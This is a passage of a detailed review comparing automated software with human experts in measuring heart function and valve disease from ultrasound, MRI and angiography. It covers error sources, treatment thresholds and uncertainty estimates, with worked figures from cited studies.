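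A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026 compared ejection fractions that a program measured from heart MRI with those from clinicians' outlines, so its results concern MRI and not ultrasound. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Cardiac MRI Beats Clinicians at Predicting Mortality*, it covered 27,382 consecutive patients, 26,106 scanned in London between 2014 and 2019 and 1,276 in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2016. The median follow-up was 5.6 years, and 3,458 patients (13%) died.

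The main measure was the concordance index, the share of patient pairs in which the measurement correctly predicts who dies first. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Comparison | Program's EF | Clinicians' EF |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance index, EF alone | 0.669 | 0.637 |
| Concordance index with age and sex | 0.781 | 0.777 |
| Akaike information criterion (lower means a better fit) | 57,936 | 58,097 |

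Used alone, the program's EF ranked about three more pairs in every hundred correctly. Adding age and sex shrank the advantage to about four in every thousand. Age predicts death so strongly that any EF adds less once age is included, and some of the program's initial advantage may have arisen because its EFs were more closely linked to age or sex. Yesil concludes that the program would rarely change an individual patient's risk category.

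The study also tested whether each EF adds information to the other. Adding the program's EF to the clinicians' improved the fit greatly (a chi-squared statistic of 168), while adding the clinicians' EF to the program's improved it only slightly (7.5). The difference, 160.5, matches the gap of 161 in the Akaike criterion that Yesil gives for the unadjusted comparison, so these tests also appear to leave out age and sex.

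The averaging argument predicts this lopsided result. If a clinician's EF is roughly the program's EF plus random error, it adds almost no information about the patient to the program's EF. If the two readings had independent errors, each would have added noticeable information to the other.

Treatment is another possible explanation. If the clinicians' EFs guided care, patients with low values were more likely to get drugs and defibrillators that lengthened their lives. That would weaken the link between the clinicians' EFs and death more than the link between the program's EFs and death, because nobody acted on the program's EFs. The study looked back at existing scans, so it can't show whether patients would live longer if the program replaced the clinicians.

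Like a correlation, the concordance index is unaffected by a constant bias. A program could score higher in this comparison and still put many people on the wrong side of the 35% ejection fraction threshold for a defibrillator.

### Outcome studies in ultrasound

The studies that compare human and automated EFs from ultrasound in this way are much smaller. *Human versus Artificial Intelligence-Based Echocardiographic Analysis as a Predictor of Outcomes* (Citro, 2022) describes one that the World Alliance Societies of Echocardiography ran in 13 hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Of 870 patients, 27.4% died over an average of 230 days. Each additional point in the program's EF went with 2.6% lower odds of death. Experts' manual EF did not predict death, and the difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.005).

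The program's readings also varied less, which fits the averaging explanation. But Asch, one of the study's two lead investigators, disclosed a research grant from Ultromics, which made the software, and a seat on the company's scientific advisory board when he presented the study (Asch, 2021, *Human vs AI-Based Echocardiography Analysis as Predictor of mortality*).

Pellikka, Strom and colleagues (2022), in *Automated analysis of limited echocardiograms*, tested Ultromics software on 488 Covid-19 patients at six American institutions. Some of the researchers worked for Ultromics. In one analysis, the automated EF was associated with death in hospital (p = 0.025), but the EF from the clinical report was not (p = 0.286). In another, which took account of when patients died, both were (p = 0.017 and p = 0.019). The software's apparent advantage therefore depended on the method of analysis.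 The clinical EFs were also a mixture, and 39% of the patients had only a visual estimate.

Merin, Gvili Perelman and colleagues (2026), in *Association of echocardiographic findings with mortality*, found no clear advantage for the automated EF in patients with a wider range of illnesses. They analysed 731 people in a Tel Aviv hospital, 95 of whom died within a year. Experts had estimated the EF by eye in steps of five points, and a commercial program, Us2.ai, calculated it by the biplane method. The area under the curve is the probability that a patient who died had a worse score than one who survived. It was 0.61 for the program's EF and 0.58 for the experts', a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models that added wall thickness and a measure of blood flow scored 0.67 and 0.66, respectively.

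The program did better than the experts (0.73 against 0.66) only when the researchers added strain, a measure of how much the heart muscle shortens, to its model. The experts did not routinely record strain, so the program's advantage came from measuring more things rather than from measuring EF more accurately.

The program's EFs were also nearly 6 points higher than the visual estimates. Merin and colleagues suggest that readers lower their estimates when they know that a patient has had a heart attack or suspect that part of the wall is weak. This would make the EF a less accurate measurement but could make it a better predictor of death, because it would reflect what the reader knows about the patient. In their models, patients with an EF of 45% or less by eye had roughly twice the odds of death, while an EF of 45% or less from the program was not significantly associated with death.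 But the cutoff did not select the same patients, since a heart that the program measured at 45% would typically have been about 39% by eye.

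## Where do experts still read better than programs, and why?

Most tests of programs report one average error for a mixed group of patients. Dembi, Patankar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Continuous Quantification of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction*, reviewed 108 studies of programs that calculate an EF from standard adult echocardiograms. The median study had a mean absolute error of 4.9 points, with limits of agreement 26 points wide. Hoffmann's two experienced readers had wider limits, 28 points with contrast agent and 40 without it. But most patient groups in the reviewed studies had a normal average EF, and few studies gave separate results for weak hearts, irregular rhythms, damaged walls or poor images. An expert might be expected to do better in those cases.

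### Poor images

When the border of the ventricle is blurred, an expert can look at the same wall in another view, inject contrast agent, estimate by eye or decline to give a number, whereas a program can use only the pixels in the clip.

In *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients*, Campbell, Petrie and colleagues (2025) tested the commercial program Us2.ai on 867 people in Glasgow whose family doctors suspected heart failure. More than half were obese, a third had a history of atrial fibrillation, and the researchers excluded nobody for poor images. A sonographer scanned each patient with a handheld device and then with a full-size machine. The table shows how often each reader could produce an EF.

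| Reader | Handheld scans | Full-size scans |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 61% | 77% |
| First human reader | 83% | 72% |
| Second human reader | 69% | 81% |

The human readers had an advantage only on the handheld scans, which had much worse images. When the program and both readers produced an EF, the program differed from the readers no more than the readers differed from each other, regardless of image quality. Qin and colleagues also found that their program SonoBase did about as well on poor images, where its EFs had a correlation of 0.85 with the reference, as it did overall (0.87). These results suggest that on poor images experts mainly get an answer more often, not that their answers are more accurate.

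The program in Dresden also could not measure 118 of the 1,007 hearts that the cardiologists traced, even after a doctor had chosen the right clips for it.

Experts also have some options that these programs lack. In Glasgow, doctors found 44 patients with an EF of 40% or less, and in three of them they could not trace the ventricle and relied on a visual estimate. Campbell and colleagues also expected 10% to 15% of patients to need contrast agent, but avoided it because the program's developers had not trained it on contrast images. This gap may not last, as *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* lists a program that recognises views in images with and without contrast.

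### Foreshortened and mislabelled views

A program that reads stored clips cannot move the probe. If the image is foreshortened, even a perfect outline gives the wrong length, but an operator who notices can scan again.

Software can now help operators avoid foreshortened images while they scan. Sabo and colleagues tested a display that turned a line from green to yellow when the ventricle's length differed by more than 3 mm between views, and warned the operator if the apex moved by more than 8 mm. The share of examinations foreshortened by at least 5 mm fell from 24% to 4% among sonographers who used the display, and from 29% to 23% among those who did not. Recognising a foreshortened image therefore no longer requires an expert, although a person still has to correct it.

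Programs also mislabel views. In *View Classification and Object Detection in Cardiac Ultrasound to Localize Valves* (2023), a program labelled 97.6% of test images correctly but did worst on the apical five-chamber view, which differs from the four-chamber view by showing the start of the aorta. The aorta can look very small while the heart contracts, so some frames resemble a four-chamber view. A person watching the whole loop sees the aorta reappear and can tell the two views apart.

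Results outside the training hospital vary. The Dresden cardiologists found no mislabelled apical views. In *Multiview deep learning improves detection of major cardiac conditions from echocardiography* (Barrios, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), a program from the University of California, San Francisco, labelled only 79% of 350 videos from Montreal correctly. Its four-chamber labels were all correct, but about one in nine of its two-chamber labels was wrong. A biplane EF needs both views, so such an error would spoil the measurement unless a person or another program caught it.

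### Irregular rhythm

In atrial fibrillation, an EF from a single beat can mislead. Programs have the advantage here because measuring another beat takes them almost no extra time. The Dresden program measured every beat in a clip, while the cardiologists averaged three in patients with an irregular rhythm. The program in *Fully automated analysis of cardiotoxicity surveillance echocardiograms* also averages all available beats and discards low-confidence measurements. If the EF varied from beat to beat with a standard deviation of 6 points, the random error would be 3.5 points after averaging three beats and 1.9 points after averaging ten.

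About a quarter of the Dresden patients were not in a normal rhythm. Sveric and colleagues found that the average gap between program and cardiologist did not differ significantly across normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and pacing by an implanted device. They did not compare the scatter, which could still be larger in irregular rhythms.

It is harder to decide whether to trust an EF measured during atrial fibrillation. According to *Deep learning algorithm for predicting left ventricular systolic dysfunction in atrial fibrillation*, an echocardiogram taken during the arrhythmia may underestimate the true EF, especially when the heart is beating fast. A cardiologist who knows that the rhythm began yesterday can treat it and scan again. A program could at least flag that the EF may be unreliable. In *Deep learning evaluation of echocardiograms to identify occult atrial fibrillation* (Yuan,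 Stein and colleagues, 2024), a network distinguished atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm on video with an area under the curve of 0.96.

### Damage outside the view

Several well-known programs, including EchoNet-Dynamic, use only the four-chamber view. Suppose a heart attack has damaged the anterior wall, which that view does not show. The ventricle is 5.0 cm wide in both views and 9.0 cm long when full. When it empties, it shortens to 8.0 cm and narrows to 3.6 cm in the four-chamber view but only to 4.6 cm in the two-chamber view. If the ventricle is treated as a cylinder, the biplane formula gives

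$$EF = 1 - \frac{3.6 \times 4.6 \times 8.0}{5.0 \times 5.0 \times 9.0} \approx 41\%$$

A program that calculates volumes from the four-chamber view alone has to use 3.6 cm for both widths, which gives 54%. Better outlines would not fix this, because the missing information is in a different clip.

Multi-view programs such as PanEcho and EchoPrime reduce the problem. Barrios and colleagues trained a network to combine several views and detect abnormalities of the left or right ventricle. HCPLive's *New AI Model Outperforms Standard Echocardiograms in Heart Disease Detection* (2026) gives its area under the curve as 0.907, compared with 0.851 for the best single-view network.

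Programs have nearly caught up with experts at reading wall motion. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* compares six experts with a program that checks seven regions of the heart for abnormal movement. The comparison uses the F1 score, which falls when a reader misses abnormal regions or raises false alarms. The program scored about as well as the experts in six regions but lower in the anteroseptal one (75 against 89), possibly because its developers used only apical videos, while experts also look at this wall from beside the breastbone. Other experts supplied the correct answers, so the test measures agreement with experts and could favour the human readers.

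Readers also know whether the patient has had a heart attack. Merin's study suggests that this knowledge can help them find the damage, but can also lower their EF estimates.

### Infants and unusual hearts

A program learns what a ventricle looks like from its training images, so it can fail on hearts that look different. *VIDS-Seg* (Fischer and Özkan Elsen, 2026) trained three segmentation programs on adults from the Stanford dataset and tested them on children. The Dice coefficient stayed above 0.90 in children aged one and older, but fell to about 0.84 or 0.85 in infants with all three programs. If a program's outline lies wholly inside the correct one, the outline encloses 26% less area at a score of 0.85, compared with 15% less at 0.92.

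Infants' hearts have different proportions from adults' hearts and beat faster. A children's cardiologist has seen thousands of them, but no second cardiologist traced the same images in the study, so it doesn't measure how much better an expert would do than a program.

Disease can also change how the heart looks on a scan. In cardiac amyloidosis, abnormal protein builds up in the heart muscle and thickens the wall. *Uncertainty Propagation for Echocardiography Clinical Metric Estimation via Contour Sampling* (2025) tested a program on patients with several heart diseases and found that its performance fell in amyloidosis but not in the other groups. The program also overestimated some very low EFs after training only on patients with an EF of 40% or more.

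In congenital heart disease, chambers may be missing, displaced or rebuilt by surgeons. *Accuracy of Deep Learning Echocardiographic View Classification* tested a program trained on ordinary echocardiograms. It identified the view correctly in 67% of frames from normal hearts and 48% of frames from people with congenital or structural disease. A new program trained on such patients reached 76%. Later, a program trained on children's echocardiograms labelled 88.2% of views correctly in congenital disease and 91.4% in normal hearts, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Fetal and Pediatric Echocardiography*.

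Diagnosing a defect is harder than recognising views, and the gap between experts and programs is larger. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics* reports that one program's area under the curve for detecting critical defects fell to 0.77 on outside data, then rose to 0.87 after its developers retrained it on more varied examinations. More varied training data therefore narrow the gap, but such data are scarce for rare conditions. An expert can also read the surgeon's notes or work out an unfamiliar anatomy by following the blood from chamber to chamber.

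### New hospitals and scanners

Programs usually lose a little accuracy when used at a new hospital. Dembi and colleagues found 18 studies that reported mean absolute error for both data like the training data and outside data. The error was higher on outside data in 14 of them, and the median difference was 0.6 points. Bedside devices can cause bigger losses. Qin and colleagues cite a heart segmentation program trained on one manufacturer's scanners that lost 25% of its Dice score on bedside devices from other manufacturers.

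Some of the apparent loss of accuracy at a new hospital comes from the labels a program is scored against rather than the images. Barrios told HCPLive that hospitals generate their labels in different ways, so a program that reproduces one hospital's readings will look wrong at another. In Montreal, his group's program had an area under the curve of 0.909 for ventricular abnormalities, almost the same as at its home institution, despite the mislabelled views.

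There is little evidence that experts cope better than programs with a change of hospital. In Nabeshima's study, the average EFs from five Japanese hospitals differed by up to 11 points for the same patients, so a sonographer who moved from one to another would also have looked wrong by the new hospital's standard.

### Near a treatment threshold

An average error counts every patient equally, but a 6-point error matters much more at an EF of 33% than at 62%, because it can move the patient across the 35% threshold for a defibrillator. In a test that Qin and colleagues published in September 2026, SonoBase put 13 of 100 patients on the wrong side of that threshold. The patients came from CAMUS, a public set of French echocardiograms. A specialist program trained only on CAMUS misplaced 11 of them, and a difference of two patients could easily be due to chance.

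Thirteen errors in 100 sounds tolerable until they are split by direction. Qin and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.457 at this threshold, and that the program read 5.5 points too high on average. Only one set of whole numbers fits all of these results:

| | Program: 35% or below | Program: above 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: 35% or below | 7 | 12 |
| Reference: above 35% | 1 | 80 |

The program therefore missed 12 of the 19 patients whose EF would have qualified them for a defibrillator. It made 13 errors in all, compared with the 19 that would have come from calling everyone "above 35%". Seven of the 13 errors were in patients with an EF between 30% and 50%, so at least five of the missed patients had an EF below 30%, more than five points under the 35% cutoff.

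The published limits of agreement imply that the program's errors had a standard deviation of about 6.2 points around this bias. If they follow a bell curve, the chance of landing on the wrong side of 35% depends heavily on the patient's true EF:

| True EF | Program with no bias | Program that reads 5.5 points high |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 23% |
| 30% | 21% | 53% |
| 33% | 37% | 71% |
| 38% | 31% | 9% |
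| 60% | 0% | 0% |

Either program would look safe at this threshold if tested on a large group of healthy patients. The bias can at least be corrected. When Qin and colleagues fitted a straight-line correction on half of the patients and applied it to the other half, the mean absolute error fell from 6.6 to 4.95 points and kappa rose to 0.55. A hospital would need its own tracings to do the same.

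The Glasgow study had the same problem. The program's readings of handheld scans were 93% accurate at identifying an EF of 40% or less, judged against the clinic's readings of full-size scans. The reported rates correspond to 445 patients, 31 of whom had a low EF. The program found 19 of the 31 and wrongly flagged 19 others. Flagging nobody would also have been 93% accurate. The program's area under the curve was 0.96, so it ranked patients well, and a higher EF cutoff for ordering a full scan would have caught more of the patients with a low EF.

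Experts also make errors near thresholds. In the STICH trial, visual estimates missed 8% of the patients with an EF of 35% or less on MRI, and tracings missed 20%, while SonoBase missed 12 of 19 (63%). But the STICH readers expected weak hearts and the two studies used different reference measurements, so the comparison probably overstates the readers' advantage. No second expert read the 100 CAMUS hearts, so it is unknown how many of the 13 errors a person would have avoided.

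### Can a program flag its own errors?

A program would be much safer near a threshold if it could warn that a reading is doubtful. Monte Carlo dropout is one common way to do this. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Developers can leave it on after training, run the same video through the network many times and treat the spread of the answers as the uncertainty.

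Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues ran each video 20 times this way and found no correlation between the spread and the size of the error. Their network used dropout only in its last layer, so the spread was nearly the same for every video. The method might do better in a network with more dropout. Training the network to predict its own variance worked better, giving the correlation of 0.29 mentioned earlier.

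That correlation looks poor, but even perfect forecasts would not reach 1, because a program with a typical error of 8 points on a difficult scan will sometimes be only 1 point off by luck. If errors follow a bell curve and their typical size varies between patients by a fraction *c* of its average, perfect forecasts have a correlation with the actual errors of

$$r = \frac{c\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{1 + c^2 - 2/\pi}}$$

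For *c* = 0.25 this is 0.31, and for *c* = 0.5 it is 0.51. A value of 0.29 could therefore mean that the program forecasts its errors well but all its scans are about equally difficult, or that difficulty varies a lot and the program detects only part of that variation. Either way, the forecast can't single out the few patients with large errors. Cole's readers were no better at judging which of their own readings to trust.

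Programs also need to flag hearts unlike those they trained on, because their errors are larger on such hearts. Fischer and Özkan Elsen compared maps of a program's uncertainty with maps of its errors. For ten networks trained from different random starting points, the correlation was 0.39 in infants, and 0.54 after the researchers rescaled the networks' confidence using adult data. Their own method, which is designed to become less certain when an image differs from the training set, reached 0.62.

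These maps show which parts of the border are doubtful, and they were about as good in infants as in older children. The study doesn't show whether total uncertainty rises enough in infants to trigger an alert, and Fischer and Özkan Elsen concede that the signal may need further calibration before it can be used as an alert. In the amyloidosis test, the uncertainty estimates became less reliable in the same patients for whom the program performed worse.

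Detecting an unfamiliar image is also a different task from detecting a wrong answer. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), a study of fetal ultrasound, networks trained to identify the scanner were best at spotting unfamiliar images, but networks trained to identify the anatomical view were better at deciding when a program that labels views should decline to answer.

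Experts don't have a consistent rule for declining to estimate EF either. The two laboratory readers in Glasgow worked from the same handheld scans, but one gave no EF for 17% of them and the other for 31%. After declining, an expert can order contrast, an MRI or another scan, which a program that reads stored clips can't do.

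## Does the same pattern hold for valves, the right ventricle and other medical images?

For the EF, visual estimation and tracing differed from MRI by about the same amount, partly because errors in the full and empty volumes tend to cancel. Errors in other measurements often don't cancel this way. Whether measurement is more accurate than visual estimation depends on how well the formula's assumptions fit the organ, how much the formula magnifies small errors, and whether a reader estimating by eye has something definite to compare the image with.

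### Leaking valves

In mitral regurgitation, the mitral valve does not close fully, so blood leaks back into the left atrium with each beat. Colour Doppler, an ultrasound mode that displays the speed of blood as colour, shows the leak as a bright jet. The quickest way to grade the leak is to look at the jet's size. *Quantification of primary mitral regurgitation by echocardiography* notes that this is still very common and advises against it. The colours show the speed of the blood rather than the amount, and the jet's appearance changes with the machine's settings.

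The usual measured alternative is the proximal isovelocity surface area (PISA) method. Blood speeds up as it converges on the hole from all sides. At one known speed, the aliasing velocity *V*ₐ, the display jumps from one colour to another, which draws a sharp edge shaped roughly like a half-sphere around the hole. The reader measures its radius, *r*. All the leaking blood crosses this half-sphere, whose area is 2π*r*², at the speed *V*ₐ. The same blood then passes through the hole at the jet's peak speed, so the area of the hole is

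$$A = \frac{2\pi r^2\, V_a}{V_{peak}}$$

With *V*ₐ = 40 cm/s, a peak speed of 500 cm/s and a radius of 0.9 cm, the area of the hole is 0.41 cm². Cardiologists commonly call a leak severe when this area is 0.40 cm² or more. Measuring the radius as 0.8 cm gives 0.32 cm², and measuring it as 1.0 cm gives 0.50 cm². Because the formula squares the radius, a radius 10% too large makes the flow 21% too large. The radius is measured from the hole to the coloured edge. The American Society of Echocardiography (2017) notes that the edge is usually easy to find but that readers have more trouble locating the hole.

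Cardiologists did not agree much better when they measured mitral leaks than when they judged them by eye. *Reproducibility of Mitral Regurgitation Quantitation* (Crawford, 2010) reports that Biner and colleagues asked 18 experienced cardiologists at 11 centres to assess the same images of 16 patients. The kappa for agreement on whether a leak was severe was 0.32 with jet size, 0.28 with the width of the jet at its narrowest point and 0.37 with PISA. Cardiologists at the same hospital disagreed as much as those at different hospitals. All the patients had moderately severe or severe leaks, so most were near the dividing line, and a group with a wider range of severity would have given higher kappas.

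Readers agreed more closely on leaks around replacement aortic valves when they judged them by eye than when they calculated their size. In *A granular approach to improve reproducibility of the echocardiographic assessment*, four observers read 50 echocardiograms. Their intraclass correlation was 0.87 for a visual score of the jet's features and 0.47 for the calculated area of the hole. The leaks were small, averaging 16 ml, and the observers' calculated volumes differed by an average of 13 ml.

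The PISA formula also has errors that careful measurement can't remove. It treats the hole as round, but when a valve leaks because the ventricle has stretched, the hole is often a long slit. In simulations cited by the American Society of Echocardiography, the resulting underestimate was 8% for a hole three times as long as it is wide, 17% for five times and 35% for ten times. When a valve leaks for only part of the contraction, a calculation from the moment of peak flow can overestimate the leak. Three-dimensional colour imaging avoids the half-sphere assumption, and its results also varied less between readers in *Quantification of regurgitation in mitral valve prolapse*. It still underestimates flow that runs across the ultrasound beam.

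Comparisons with MRI suggest that overestimation is more common in practice. MRI usually measures the leak by subtraction. If the ventricle ejects 150 ml and 80 ml goes out through the aorta, 70 ml has leaked back. *Discordance between MRI and echocardiography in the assessment of mitral regurgitation severity* compares the two methods' grades in 103 patients:

| Ultrasound grade | Mild on MRI | Moderate on MRI | Severe on MRI |
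|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 19 | 10 | 2 |
| Severe | 20 | 25 | 13 |

The grades matched in 37 patients, while ultrasound gave the higher grade in 64 and the lower grade in 2. A later study of 152 patients used the American society's scheme, which combines several signs. *Echo vs. Cardiac MRI for Grading Mitral Regurgitation Severity* (Crawford, 2022) reports that only 52% of the leaks that met the scheme's criteria for "definitely severe" were severe on MRI by the volume of blood that leaked, and 31% by the share of blood that leaked. No leak that lasted for only part of the contraction was severe on MRI, which fits the explanation that brief leaks look too big on ultrasound.

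MRI may not be right either, as its own two measures disagree. The best evidence in its favour comes from patients who had surgery. In *Discordance between echocardiography and MRI in the assessment of mitral regurgitation severity* (2015), 26 patients had another MRI five to seven months after a valve operation. The shrinkage of the ventricle correlated at 0.85 with the leak measured by MRI beforehand and at 0.32 with the ultrasound estimate. This comparison probably makes MRI look more accurate than it is. If the researchers calculated the leak by subtraction, they used the volume of the full ventricle before surgery to calculate both the leak and the shrinkage, so an error in that volume would shift both in the same direction. The shared error would have to be large to explain the whole gap between the correlations.

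For mitral valve leaks, values calculated from ultrasound measurements didn't correlate better with MRI than the PISA radius alone. *A Comparative Assessment of Echocardiographic Parameters for Determining Primary Mitral Regurgitation Severity* (Uretsky and Argulian, 2018) compared the two methods in 112 patients. The correlation with the leak measured by MRI was 0.65 for the radius, 0.65 for the calculated area of the hole and 0.52 for the calculated volume of the leak. The size of the full ventricle had a correlation of 0.56.

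Ultrasound can also measure the leak by subtracting the flow through one valve from the flow through another, but the difference is small and carries the errors of both measurements. The American Society of Echocardiography cites a three-dimensional method whose 95% limits of agreement with MRI were ±18.9 ml at the mitral valve and ±17.8 ml at the aortic valve. Combining these gives limits of √(18.9² + 17.8²), or ±26 ml, for the difference, while the threshold for a severe leak is 60 ml.

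Different formulas can put the same patient in different severity grades. *Intraoperative Quantification of Severe Mitral Regurgitation*, published in February 2026, compared PISA, a three-dimensional volume method and a flow calculation in 85 patients, and found mostly poor to fair agreement on the grade. When the researchers combined each measurement with other signs of severity, the kappa between PISA and the volume method reached 0.62. Part of that increase is automatic if both methods used the same added signs.

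Programs now grade valve leaks well when judged against the kind of expert readings used to train them. *Mitral regurgitation detection and central/eccentric classification using transformer‐based deep learning* (2026) describes a program that detected mitral leaks with 92% accuracy in 217 new patients, about as well as physicians of middle seniority. *Automated echocardiographic detection of mitral valve prolapse and mitral regurgitation* (2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.877 for picking out moderate-to-severe or severe leaks in patients with a bulging mitral valve. For the tricuspid valve, on the right side of the heart, Vrudhula, Vukadinovic and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Deep Learning Phenotyping of Tricuspid Regurgitation in Echocardiography*, report an area under the curve of at least 0.928 for significant leaks in separate test groups. Eini, Houshmand and colleagues,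 in *Accuracy of machine learning models for mitral regurgitation severity assessment* (2026), pooled studies of mitral leaks and also found good performance, but few tests on outside data.

What a program is trained to reproduce matters more for valve leaks than for EF. DELINEATE, a Columbia University program described in *Cardiac imaging highlights from European Society of Cardiology 2024*, was trained on 65,301 echocardiograms to reproduce cardiologists' six grades. If cardiologists overestimate leaks as often as the MRI comparison suggests, a program that matches them perfectly will overestimate leaks just as often.

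### Narrowed aortic valves

In aortic stenosis, the valve between the left ventricle and the aorta opens too little. Ultrasound measures the speed of the blood directly, but grading also uses the area of the opening. Readers calculate it with the continuity equation, which relies on the fact that the same blood passes through the outflow tract just below the valve and then through the valve:

$$A_{valve} = \frac{\pi}{4}\,d^2 \times \frac{VTI_{tract}}{VTI_{valve}}$$

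Here *d* is the diameter of the outflow tract, and each *VTI* (velocity-time integral) is the distance the blood travels at that point in one beat. Suppose *d* is 2.2 cm and the blood travels 22 cm in the outflow tract and 80 cm at the valve. The valve area is then 1.05 cm², or 0.58 cm² per square metre of body surface in a person with 1.8 m², which is severe stenosis because it is below the limit of 0.6. If the reader measures *d* as 2.3 cm instead, the area per square metre is 0.63 cm², and the stenosis is moderate.

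*Echocardiographic Evaluation of Aortic Stenosis* calls the outflow tract diameter the largest source of error in the continuity equation. The diameter typically varies by 5% to 8%, and because the equation squares it, the valve area varies by 10% to 17%. In *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice*, the diameter had the lowest intraclass correlation of 13 measurements, 0.64, although its coefficient of variation, 4.3%, was about the same as the EF's. The correlation is low mainly because the diameters covered a narrow range, with half of them between 1.97 and 2.15 cm. In another small test, reported in *Comparison between cardiovascular magnetic resonance and transthoracic doppler echocardiography*, two readers' valve areas differed by 9% on the same images, and by 12% in five people scanned twice.

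Even a perfectly measured diameter would give the wrong area, because the outflow tract is oval. Maes, Pierard and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of left ventricular outflow tract ellipticity on the grading*, studied 190 patients with severe stenosis and a normal EF. On MRI the tract measured 2.2 by 2.8 cm. Ultrasound readers measured the short diameter with an average error of 0.1 mm, but the formula treated it as the diameter of a circle, which gave an area of 3.7 cm² instead of the real 4.9 cm². Using the real area made the calculated valve opening 29% larger and moved 49 patients from severe to moderate. They included 30 of the 70 patients (43%) whose valve area had indicated severe stenosis but whose pressure difference across the valve had not.

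Every patient had entered the study as severe by the circular formula, and the correction always enlarges the area, so it could only move patients out of the severe group. The corrected areas do agree better with the pressure difference across the valve, the other main sign of severity. At 40 mmHg, the threshold for severe stenosis by that measure, the fitted valve area was 0.41 with the circle and 0.59 with the real shape, almost exactly the 0.6 limit. In 75 patients with suitable three-dimensional ultrasound, tracing the tract directly gave nearly the same area as MRI (5.1 and 4.9 cm²), so the way to fix the error is to measure the tract's real shape rather than to make readers more consistent.

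### The right ventricle

The right ventricle wraps around the left, and its crescent-shaped cavity has no geometric model equivalent to the left's stack of elliptical discs. Readers often judge its function by eye. Schneider, Ran and colleagues (2019) tested how well this works in *Visual assessment of right ventricular function by echocardiography*. They showed ten clips to 868 users of an online ultrasound course in 99 countries. Each clip was a good four-chamber view of a patient who had also had an MRI. Half the patients had a normal right ventricle, with an EF of 50% or more on MRI.

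| Self-rated experience | Reduced function recognised | Normal function recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 95.8% | 42.5% |
| Intermediate | 96.5% | 54.6% |
| Advanced | 96.8% | 52.8% |
| Expert | 97.1% | 55.7% |

Readers almost never missed a weak ventricle, but even experts called 44% of the normal ones weak. Beyond the beginner stage, experience made little difference, as with the left ventricle. Schneider and colleagues suggest that readers were afraid of overlooking disease, which is plausible in an online test where a false alarm has no consequences. Seeing only one view may also have made them cautious.

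Simple measurements on the same ten patients looked much better. TAPSE, the distance that the ring of the tricuspid valve moves toward the apex, separated the normal from the weak ventricles in all ten, while 74% of visual judgements were correct. That result is fragile, because the limit is 17 mm and TAPSE was exactly 17 mm in one patient with a normal ventricle and 16 mm in two with weak ones. *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice* found a measurement error of 2.3 mm between two readers, so a second reader could easily have put any of the three on the wrong side. A single distance can't describe a chamber whose parts contract differently, and TAPSE did far worse in patients with high pressure in the lung arteries, for whom *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications in Pulmonary Hypertension (PH)* gives an area under the curve of 0.67 for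 detecting an EF of 45% or less.

Combining measurements with the visual impression helps more reliably. In *Accuracy and interobserver concordance of echocardiographic assessment of right ventricular size* (2012), 15 readers graded 12 patients by eye, then again with five measurements. Judged against MRI, their accuracy in grading the function of normal ventricles rose from 52% to 84%, and agreement between readers on normal versus abnormal rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.66. Mildly reduced function remained difficult to grade, with 56% correct. Some of the improvement may come from the readers seeing the same hearts a second time.

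In *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice*, the coefficient of variation between readers was 10.9% for the right ventricle's fractional area change, the share by which the chamber's traced area shrinks in one slice, and 4.4% for the left ventricle's EF. The fractional area change has to shift by more than about 11 points to stand out from the disagreement between readers, compared with 6.4 points for the EF.

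Readers do better by eye when the image contains something to compare against. In a four-chamber view, they can compare the right ventricle with the left, which is normally larger. *Interobserver reliability of echocardiography for prognostication of normotensive patients with pulmonary embolism* studied people with a blood clot in the lung, which strains the right ventricle. Two cardiologists agreed in 64 of 73 patients on whether the right ventricle looked larger than the left, a kappa of 0.65. For the measured ratio of the two widths, the intraclass correlation was 0.55. The margins of error overlap, so the study doesn't prove that visual judgment is more reliable here, but measuring did not noticeably improve agreement.

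Programs also lack a formula for the right ventricle, but they can learn from MRI instead. One program in the pulmonary hypertension review predicted the right ventricle's MRI-measured EF from ordinary two-dimensional ultrasound with a mean absolute error of 7.7 points, somewhat worse than most programs' error for the left ventricle. Its area under the curve for detecting an EF of 45% or less was 0.87, far above that of TAPSE, and for severe weakness it matched that of expert sonographers' area measurements. EchoNet-RV, described in *Artificial intelligence-enabled echocardiographic assessment of right ventricular function* (2026), instead learned to measure the area change from 7,169 videos that experts had annotated, so it still relies on a flat slice, which describes the right ventricle poorly.

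### Coronary arteries

In stress echocardiography, a drug makes the heart work harder while a reader watches for walls that move badly. *Quantitative approach using multiple single parameters versus visual assessment* found that this visual reading detected coronary disease more accurately than any single measurement of the wall's speed or deformation. No single measurement worked in every part of the wall. The reference was a coronary angiogram, an X-ray film of dye flowing through the heart's arteries, which doctors also judged by eye.

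Doctors usually read angiograms by eye, comparing the narrowest point of an artery with the normal stretch beside it and estimating the percentage of the diameter that is lost. Quantitative coronary angiography (QCA) makes the same comparison using software that finds the edges of the dye. For patients with typical symptoms, guidelines recommend considering treatment when the narrowing reaches about 70%, or 50% in the left main artery.

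Doctors tend to overestimate coronary narrowings when they judge them by eye. *Coronary stenosis assessment* (2026) cites a study in which doctors judged 213 narrowings to be 70% or more, but 56 of them (26%) measured less than 70% by quantitative coronary angiography (QCA). Some narrowings chosen because they looked severe will inevitably measure lower, so the average difference is better evidence of bias. Visual estimates were 8.2 percentage points higher than QCA on average, with a standard deviation of 8.4. If those errors follow a bell curve, a narrowing that measures 65% will be judged 70% or more about two times in three. In the 2026 study's own patients, visual estimates were 5.8 points higher. Disagreement between readers ranges from 6.9% to 26.4% in the studies cited by *Evaluation of stenoses using AI video models applied to coronary angiography*.

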